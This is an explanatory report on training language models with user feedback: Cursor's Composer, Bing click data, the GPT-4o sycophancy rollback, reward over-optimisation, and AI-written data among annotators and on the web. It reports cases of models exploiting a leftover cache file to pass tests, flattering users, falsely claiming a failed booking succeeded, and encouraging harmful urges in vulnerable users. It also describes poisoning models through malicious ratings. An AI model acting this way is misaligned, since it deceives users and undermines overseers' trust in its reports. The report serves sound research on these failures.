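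Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the training infrastructure, adds that a real user's request usually produces only one attempt. In a simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times. If 12 of 16 attempts fail, the developer can see what the four successful ones did differently. With only one live attempt, the developer can't easily tell whether a failure means the model did badly or the task was nearly impossible.

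A bad attempt in a simulation also wastes only computing time, not a customer's time. Cursor therefore uses simulations to teach Composer how to reason and use tools, then refines it with live feedback, which Dzhulgakov calls "the cherry on top".

### Compute, synthetic tasks and automatic tests

Much of Composer's progress probably has other causes. Composer 2, released in March 2026, started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on a large amount of code and then used reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the main lesson was to scale up training while keeping it close to the work the model will do. Knowing how people use Cursor helps keep training close to that work, even when the reward doesn't include users' reactions.

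Composer 2.5 has the same base model as Composer 2, so the base model can't explain the improvement. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes it to new learning methods, harder simulated tasks and more training, including 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. It does not list live feedback among the causes.

Many of these tasks need no human judgement once Cursor has set them up. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests then check the result. A developer can make the next task harder as soon as the model solves the current one, without waiting for a programmer to bring a harder one.

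Models can also exploit loopholes in automatic tests. Composer 2.5 once used a leftover cache file to recover part of the deleted code. But where tests or proof checkers work well, having users is much less of an advantage. DeepSeekMath-V2, for instance, learned from contest problems and graded proofs rather than from chatbot users' reactions.

Comparisons with rival models don't settle the matter either, because the companies behind them also have their own coding tools and users. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent coding index, behind GPT-5.5 with 65 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 67. Composer's clearer advantage was cost, at $0.44 per task in its fast mode compared with $4.14 for Opus at its highest setting. Cassano's explanation is that a model with limited capacity can do more if it uses all that capacity for one job. On this view, usage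 data helps a company build a cheaper specialized model, which is commercially valuable even if it does little to advance frontier capabilities.

SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, as Moon (2026) reports in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. That price also covers customers, staff and software, so it does not measure the data's value. When the sale closed in August 2026, Cursor (2026) emphasised access to SpaceX's chips. Cursor had already announced that it was training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, using ten times the compute. If that model does better, the extra compute will be the obvious explanation, and outsiders will have no way to separate its effect from that of the data.

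### Evidence from web search

Better measurements come from web search. Search engines learn from clicks much as Tab learns from accepted suggestions, and regulators have long debated whether Google's larger supply of clicks protects it from competitors. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) estimated both how much results improve with more data and how users respond to better results.

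One study used logs from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to estimate the value of data. It followed 43,991 search terms for a year, all of them terms that Bing had no record of from the previous year. As more people searched for a term, Bing learned which result to put first, and users became more likely to click on it.

The people searching can also change. Early searchers for a news story may want to read about it, while later ones may only want to check a date. The researchers therefore counted only changes in clicks that they could attribute to changes in the top result.

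Each doubling of the data raised the click rate by about half a percentage point, so going from one search to 5,000 added 6.1 points. Access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. Two earlier studies found similar gains over comparable ranges.

The researchers measured users' response in a field experiment with 2,354 people. They paid some Google users to switch to Bing and, for part of this group, used a browser extension to reverse the order of Bing's ordinary results. This made the results noticeably worse, but Bing's market share in that group fell by only 3.4 percentage points, though the true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points.

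With these estimates, the data loop made changes in market share only about 1% larger, a *g* of roughly 0.01. Giving Bing all of Google's data left Google's share of the US desktop market at 88.9%. Most Google users would not notice that Bing had improved, because they never use it. When the researchers paid people $10 to try Bing for two weeks, a third of those who switched chose to keep it.

Allcott and colleagues call their analysis of data more speculative than the rest of the study, because it covers only new search terms and depends on strong assumptions. One of them, Gentzkow, has consulted for Google on litigation, and Google has long argued that the returns to data are modest. But Microsoft, which supplied the logs, would probably have preferred the opposite result.

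The half-point figure is not a reliable estimate for language models, because a click shows only which link looked useful, whereas a programmer's correction can contain the right answer. A language model can also apply a correction to many other requests. Allcott and colleagues found similar results in a separate analysis that allowed for learning across search terms, but a search engine's ranking system may generalise less than a language model. Programmers who use a tool all day may also notice sooner than search users that a rival has improved.

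Other differences make user data less important for language models than for search engines. Cursor can generate coding tasks with tests, while Bing has to learn from real people which page they wanted. A language model also learns a great deal in pretraining, so users have less to teach it about common requests.

A large company may keep an advantage on rare requests. Nearly 39% of Bing searches were for terms that people entered fewer than 100 times in a year. The equivalent for a coding tool would be requests about an obscure programming library, on which a small company might get no feedback. More data can therefore help some users a lot even when the average benefit is small.

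### Longer tasks give rarer feedback

Composer currently gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but agents are taking on much longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to return to the user only every few hours or less often. They think the feedback will be rarer but "crisper", because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

Suppose a programmer wants a new payment page. With a short-task tool, she accepts or rejects 40 edits, some of which she later undoes. With a long-task agent, she comes back after six hours and finds that the page works but charges some customers twice. Her single complaint is much better evidence of whether the job was done than the 40 decisions are, but it doesn't show which of the agent's several hundred actions caused the double charge.

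Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Cursor partly addresses it by giving its Composer model a hint at the point where the model went wrong. For example, if Composer tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor adds a list of available tools and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to make the better choice without the hint. This works well for mistakes that software can locate, but a poor design decision in the first hour may be much harder to find.

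Longer tasks also slow the loop. If an agent works for eight hours and Cursor releases a new version every five hours, the user judges the work after Cursor has replaced the version that did it, so the data is no longer fully on-policy. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Cassano says Cursor is trying to shorten its cycle now but will have to lengthen it again as tasks grow. Users could make up for some of the lost feedback by running many agents at once, provided they still have time to check the results.

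### The missing comparison

No developer has published a comparison of a frontier model trained with and without user data. A fair comparison would give two copies of the same model the same compute, synthetic tasks and expert grades, but train only one on user data. The developer would then test both on new tasks that it had not used to choose the training data. Jin and colleagues' experiment with a small model came closest, and training on users' words added little to the score on a general test.

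Cursor's A/B tests show that live feedback can improve a finished product, but the models tested already had most of their capability. User data may also contribute in a way these tests don't measure, by helping developers decide which synthetic tasks to build or which experts to hire. If a company tried to measure its users' contribution by removing their chats from training, but kept the tasks those chats inspired, it would underestimate that contribution.

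## What goes wrong when a model learns from approval?

An A/B test shows which version of a model users prefer, but users can prefer a version that serves them worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, after users in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered people.

### The GPT-4o update

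OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. The new version praised users too readily. OpenAI wrote a week later that it had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

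The update included fresher data, changes to how the model used its memory of a user, and the new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). The company added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It did not blame the ratings alone, and it published no results for versions with only one of the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

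Adding a new signal can weaken an old one. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If only the main signal counts, the frank answer wins. If predicted ratings get 30% of the weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.61. The flattering answer wins whenever those ratings get more than 20% of the weight, even though the frank answer still scores higher on the main signal.

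OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs on fixed sets of questions before a release, generally looked good. But none of the tests it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. The A/B tests also looked good, but their measures included thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve, so they were not independent evidence.

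Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to follow the users' positive signals and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let volunteers try some versions early.

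OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Neither it nor the company's later statement promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. One reason to keep them is that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation to report it.

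### Why approval favours agreement

A mild preference for agreement can change a model a lot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training the model agrees with probability *p*. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores *g* points higher than every correcting one. After training, the probability of agreement is

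p × e^(s × g) / (p × e^(s × g) + 1 − p),

where *s* is how hard training pushes towards reward. (It equals 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty for straying from the starting model.)

If the model agrees 20% of the time at first and agreeing answers score one point higher, agreement rises to 40% when *s* is 1 and 65% when *s* is 2. If correcting answers score one point higher instead, agreement falls to 8% and 3%. Training amplifies whichever preference is in the reward. In practice, scores vary among both agreeing and correcting answers. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise agreement even when corrections score higher on average.

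To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

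Users' ratings may encourage sycophancy more than paid graders' ratings do. Chatbot users rate answers to their own questions, while paid graders usually judge answers to someone else's. A user who believes a falsehood may sincerely rate the answer that confirms it as better. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings makes models more sycophantic, but they did not test this.

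There is similar evidence from real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports on 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from December 2025. The researchers used Claude models as classifiers to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, such as those in which the model confirms a story of persecution. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. This is a correlation, and people who seek validation may rate more generously.

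About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, most often through sycophantic validation. The potential for any of the three kinds of distortion was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. A model developer therefore has more reason to trust a thumbs-up for working code than for relationship advice.

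One remedy is to subtract points from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement. In the example above, it is one point, equal to the advantage that agreeing answers had. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a belief through what it leaves out. The researchers did not train a model with their penalty, so its effect on the model's other abilities is unknown.

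### Over-optimisation

Training on approval can go wrong even when the people giving it have no bias towards agreement. A reward model only approximates their judgement, and a model that keeps raising its score eventually does so by exploiting the reward model's errors, which is called over-optimisation. One example is the medical model that lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain while its training reward kept rising.

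*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the classic description of the problem. Collecting enough human judgements to measure it would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models, and tracked the gold model's score as a stand-in for true quality.

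They used two methods. Best-of-*n* generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The gain in true quality, *R*, followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

Here *d* measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant *a* sets how quickly quality rises at first, and *b* sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the reward model and its data.

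For best-of-*n*, *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and quality peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). The table uses invented constants, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result here than choosing from ten. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so a developer who watches only that score would think the answers were steadily improving.

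More data postponed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. In one test, four times as much data helped considerably, but training on the same data four times did not help. A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve quality at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

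Training directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to these methods, using GPT-4's comparisons to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality either.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added a rule for how far a given amount of data allows a developer to go. The best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

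√(the smaller of log M and K),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence, or *d*². Once *K* reaches about log *M*, moving further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. With a thousand comparisons that limit is about 7, and with a million it is about 14. A thousand times as much data therefore doubles the permitted divergence but raises the gain by only 41%.

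The dependence on *M* held up well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser. That is encouraging for ratings from careless users, whose mistakes are mostly random.

Flattery is different because the errors in the ratings all lean the same way. In both the 2022 and the 2026 experiments, the labels came from the same gold model that measured true quality, so more labels brought the reward model closer to the truth. If users reward flattery, more ratings only make the reward model better at predicting how much they like it. Stopping early still limits the damage, but a developer needs a different source of judgement to correct the bias.

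### A model that learns from its users every night

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a model keeps learning from its own work for weeks or months. The experiments used open models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Each day, a model attempted 30 tasks, a simulated user reacted to each attempt, and a judge decided which attempts the model would train on that night. There were 127 runs, which Kongsilp calls lives, and the longest lasted a year.

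Most of the experiments took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the smaller model had to find and buy what a user had asked for. Kongsilp first compared several judges over 14 days, with up to five lives for each. The scores are averages out of 100 on purchases the model had not practised.

| Who chose the lessons | What the choice depended on | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | Whether the purchase truly matched the request | 63 |
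| The user | A clear verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model, hearing the user | Its steps and purchase, plus the user's words | 23 |
| Nobody | No training | 14 |

The models that judged themselves learned quickly, averaging 55 after a week, and then lost most of what they had learned. Over a year, five lives in which the model judged itself while hearing the user peaked at an average of 52 and ended at 5. In one life, the model learned from the true outcome and stayed between 55 and 64 for most of the year.

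Kongsilp therefore tried a separate judge, a small model that read only the user's request and reaction and never changed during a life. An early version could give failed attempts high scores when users were polite. After one failed attempt, a simulated shopper wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the judge gave the attempt the top score. In three of five lives, the model trained on one to three such failures on the first night, scored between 0 and 3 the next day, and never recovered.

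A few wrong lessons could do this because the model had mainly learned to finish a purchase, and the failures it was thanked for taught it to give up instead. Two weeks of correct lessons raised the share of test tasks on which it bought something from 19% to 99%, but the products it bought matched the requests no better than before.

The next version first checked whether the reaction gave a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, this reduced the share of give-ups and polite complaints it counted as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of its five lives scored 53–60 on day 14, close to the true-outcome lives, while the fifth collapsed after learning from one give-up. But by day 60 the four had fallen to 9–22, even though at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. They got about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the true-outcome lives. Having so few lessons may have caused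 the decline, but Kongsilp did not test this separately.

Across 97 two-week lives, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to end with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. This correlation overstates the effect of bad lessons, because a model that has stopped buying produces only failures. Without the true-outcome lives, the correlation was −0.61.

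The first night gives better evidence, since all lives start at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with the separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 0–3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

The comparison between judges is flawed because the model retried rejected attempts under every judge except the true outcome, and its training included the resulting preference pairs. This may explain some of the gap between the true outcome and the other judges. Larger models may also judge their own work better.

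### When the user can't see the result

Kongsilp based the simulated shoppers' reactions on whether the purchase was right. In a second test bed, τ²-bench, the customer, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, lacked this information. The model worked in customer service, changing bookings and orders in a database that the customer could not see.

The separate judge read these customers correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it chose as lessons, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. In one, the agent did not cancel all the flights a customer had asked it to cancel, and the customer replied in French that this was perfect.

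A better reader of reactions could not have fixed this, because a reaction carries no information that the user lacked. How much a thank-you reveals depends on how often customers give one after a success and after a failure:

odds of success given thanks = odds of success × (rate of thanks after success / rate of thanks after failure).

Before any training, the judge found approval after 50% of completed retail tasks and 6% of failed ones. For airline tasks, it found approval after 6% of completed tasks and 30% of failed ones. If an agent completes 20% of its tasks, approval would raise the chance that it had completed a given task from 20% to 68% in retail, but lower it to 5% for the airline. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 34 approvals. A likely reason for the airline result is that some airline tasks require a refusal, and few customers express approval when an agent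 correctly refuses them a refund.

After 30 days of this training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. It also fell, but only to 13%, when the model learned only from true successes. Most of those successes came from airline tasks, and the model got worse at other tasks, so training only on successful work can also narrow a model. With three runs per judge, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The experiment is good evidence that thanks can be a poor guide to success, but weaker evidence of how much learning from thanks harms a model.

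Real customers may be less polite than simulated ones, but they too can approve of a wrong answer when they lack the information to judge it. For example, a person who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together can be grateful for a confident wrong answer. A larger model would not help, because the user would still lack that information.

Kongsilp suggests learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes wherever they exist. Users' later actions can also help, because someone who sends a polite message may still return a product that failed. Cursor similarly measures how many edits stay in the code. For the medicine question, a developer would need a pharmacist to check the answer.

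### Manipulating the users most open to it

A model trained on user feedback can learn to mislead its users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this in simulations by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on simulated thumbs ratings. In one scenario, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. The simulated users could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

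In another scenario, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as using drugs or acting violently. At first, all the users approved when the model encouraged these urges, and it learned to encourage them. The researchers then made the test more realistic by having only 2% of users approve. The model still learned to encourage those users, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from background details, such as being easily convinced.

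Targeting vulnerable users works because it doesn't lower approval among other users. Suppose harmful encouragement raises approval from 40% to 90% among 2% of users and doesn't change it among the rest. Average approval then rises by one percentage point. An A/B test would show a small improvement, and a tester who did not resemble the vulnerable users would see nothing wrong.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity also did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on these tests, which could make a developer more confident in a model that was little safer.

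Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. A filter removes only the tactics it detects, so training still rewards the others. Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits was a milder example of a model switching tactics.

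Language models simulated the users and their ratings, and the researchers chose scenarios where they expected trouble. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users give such ratings, which is plausible. The GPT-4o update later showed that a widely used model can drift towards flattery, but not that the model singled out particular people. OpenAI found that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, and memory gives a model the personal details it would need to target particular users.

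Paid graders are harder to exploit in this way. The model usually has no information about the individual grader, so it can learn to exploit only weaknesses that many graders share. This is a good reason to use independent graders for conversations about health, money or relationships, even though they cost more than the user's own ratings.

### Deliberate corruption through ratings

Some users may want to change how a model behaves for everyone else. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in an experiment that a user with no special access could do this with only prompts and ratings. Training on the malicious ratings made small open models more likely to accept invented facts and false financial news, and to write insecure code. The models' scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

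Having many honest users gave little protection. In the test with false news, the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the data. A hundred had a measurable effect, which remained strong when the researchers added 10,000 ordinary ratings. The researchers suggest that the malicious ratings all push in one direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects and so don't cancel them.

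These results came from questions with two possible answers. Planting a false claim was much harder when the model wrote freely. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it repeated an invented fact in only 16% of its answers. Insecure code was easier to induce, probably because the model could already write it, and training only had to make it do so more often. Hillel and colleagues could not test commercial services, which may have undisclosed safeguards.

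Hillel and colleagues urge developers to audit and clean feedback before training. Cleaning is difficult because a malicious rating can look normal. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image generators, statistical detectors caught at most 8.6% of poisoned preference pairs at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 pairs were poisoned, the best of these detectors would catch 86 and wrongly flag 4,950.

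Training methods designed to tolerate bad data also helped only partly, weakening the planted preference without reversing it. To remove the preference afterwards, the developer has to know what the attacker planted.

Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute would make an attack harder, although an attacker can open more accounts. Developers could also use ratings to choose which answers experts examine, and train on the experts' judgements instead of the ratings. A malicious thumbs-up would then waste a few minutes of an expert's time, but it would not be used as a reward.

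## How much of the human data is now written by AI?

An expert's judgement can correct a model's mistakes only if the expert didn't copy it from a model. Graders, survey workers and students can ask a chatbot for the answer, and web crawlers collect AI-written pages along with human ones. The best current estimates are that AI wrote about 1% of submissions on one well-regarded survey platform and about a quarter of web pages. Nobody seems to have published a usable figure for expert contractors or student essays.

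### How detectors distort the figures

Many estimates rely on software that predicts whether AI wrote a text. Suppose 200 of 1,000 texts are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the human texts. It flags 180 AI texts and 40 human ones, so the estimate is 22% instead of 20%.

If only 20 of the 1,000 texts are AI-written, the same detector flags 18 of them and 49 human texts. It reports 6.7%, more than three times the true share, and nearly three-quarters of the texts it flags are human. The correction is

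true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

This gives (22 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 20% in the first case and (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 2% in the second. But the correction depends on knowing the error rates. If we wrongly believed the false-alarm rate was 6%, we would get 19% and 0.8%, so a small error can badly distort the estimate when the share is small, though it has little effect when the share is large.

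The error rate measured in a detector's own tests can be badly wrong for other text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set a detector to flag 1% of human English texts in a standard test set. They then ran it on web pages archived before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered them.

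### Survey workers and annotators

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made an early estimate of AI use among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had workers write summaries and used keystroke records and a classifier to look for AI use. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), researchers roughly halved AI use by asking workers to avoid it and by making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste. Chatbots are good at summarising, so we can't infer much about other tasks from either result.

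Most later studies used Prolific, which recruits people for online research, including work on AI alignment. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a keystroke check on 928 people. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) is based on self-reports, in which roughly 1,200 people were asked whether they had used AI.

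The best evidence comes from chat histories rather than guesses based on the submitted text. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched the histories to the records by time, then used a model to judge whether ChatGPT had helped with each submission.

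| Study | Platform and date of data | Method | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, 2023 | Keystrokes and a classifier | 33–46% of workers |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, 2025 | Copying and pasting, or admission | 84% of 49 workers |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 2025 | Copying and pasting, or admission | 8% of 50 workers |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, 2025 | Keystrokes, checked by hand | About 9% of workers |
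| *Hybrid Panels* | Prolific, 2026 | Self-report of using AI to produce answers | 6% of workers |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | Matched chat histories | 1% of submissions; 68% of workers at least once |

The last row shows that the estimate depends heavily on whether researchers count workers or submissions. Workers in that study averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so someone who asked ChatGPT for help once counts towards the 68% but adds almost nothing to the 1%.

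The task matters too. The 8% and 9% figures come from studies that asked people to write answers, while the 1% figure covers more than 127,000 studies of all kinds. The platform seems to matter most, although 41% of Xu and Malkin's Mechanical Turk workers had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been one person or group using several accounts.

The 1% could be too low because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, and 77% of the people who shared them also used another AI service more than once a month. It could also be too high because the study included only regular ChatGPT users, who probably use AI for surveys more than other workers do. The result depends heavily on whether a few heavy users took part, since 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. I would be wary of the exact figure, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots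 write most answers on Prolific.

Annotation platforms can't rely on their usual checks to catch AI-assisted work. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions clearly banned AI. Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't cover choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, such as picking the better of two chatbot responses. About half of the assisted submissions involved fixed-format answers.

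### Expert contractors and students

Staff at data companies say filtering out AI-written work is a constant battle, according to 凤凰网. One retail expert, despite a ban on chatbots, pasted her prompts into Copilot and ChatGPT and asked how to change them so that the models would fail. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-written and, if so, make it sound more human.

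One contractor's account isn't enough to estimate how often contractors use AI. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI assistance on longer and better-paid tasks, which is a reason to expect more of it in expert work. But data companies monitor contractors' screens and have other workers review the results, so the rate among their contractors could be higher or lower than the survey figures.

The evidence on students is also limited. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Short Answers and Effects on Learner Performance* (Bhushan, 2025), two researchers read 1,635 short answers from learners and labelled 899 of them, or 55%, as AI-generated. The 55% can't be used to estimate how many students use AI, because the researchers included ambiguous answers to test a detector. They also had no record of whether a learner or an AI wrote each answer, and they agreed with each other only moderately.

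Older collections of student work, such as the University of Michigan papers, don't have this problem because they predate ChatGPT. In newer collections, a teacher's grade for an AI-written essay may still be a sound judgement of the text, but the essay won't show the mistakes that students make.

### What copied answers do to labels

When a grader copies a model's answer, the developer records the model's opinion as a human one. Suppose a model agrees with independent graders on 70% of items. If the graders copy its answer on a third of the items, measured agreement rises to 80%:

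(1/3 × 100%) + (2/3 × 70%) = 80%.

The model hasn't improved, but a developer who uses agreement with people as a measure of quality would think it had.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 annotators. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a model and could accept or reject them.

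The researchers then scored GPT-4's own labels against the human ones using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster.

GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the speakers. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while annotators who saw the suggestions found 19. The task is subjective and has no answer key, so some of the extra labels may be reasonable. But a developer could not use labels made with GPT-4's suggestions to check whether GPT-4 labels these conversations as people do.

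Using a different company's chatbot may not help much. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other more closely (0.62) than either matched the labels of unaided people (0.47 and 0.44). A grader who consults one model could therefore make another look better too.

Comparing graders with each other doesn't solve the problem, because graders who copy the same model will agree. In Schroeder and colleagues' study of crowd workers, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted those labels in advance. Experts might reject more suggestions.

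Removing low-quality work may not help either. In the keystroke study of 928 people, the flagged participants did up to 1.5 standard deviations better than the rest, so a developer who kept only the best-performing graders could end up with more AI-written labels. Recording keystrokes gives better evidence, and excluding a few heavy users would help if a platform could identify them. Without the top 5% of workers, the rate in Sehgal and colleagues' data falls from 1% to 0.4%.

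### Web pages

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for pretraining, and corrected for detector errors. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

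| Pages, August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most central sites, such as Wikimedia | 11.6% |
| Least central sites, such as small businesses' | 27.5% |

The 17% estimate for pages without English is especially uncertain. In tests on text from 2023-era models, the detector caught only 36% of non-English AI writing. If it catches 50% of such writing on the web, the estimate would fall to about 12%.

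In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same detector and found AI text on only 10% of English pages in July 2026. They didn't correct for the detector's mistakes, but that explains little of the gap. With a 1% false-alarm rate and the 72.5% detection rate from Visokay and colleagues' tests, the corrected figure would be (10 − 1) / (72.5 − 1) = 12.6%.

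The detector's settings probably explain more of the difference between the two studies. On pages from before ChatGPT, it flagged about 1% in Bestvater and colleagues' study and 4.5% in Visokay and colleagues'. This suggests that Bestvater and colleagues used a stricter setting and missed more lightly edited text. Visokay and colleagues also removed menus and excluded very short pages. A cautious range for English pages is therefore an eighth to a third, much wider than the statistical margins in either study.

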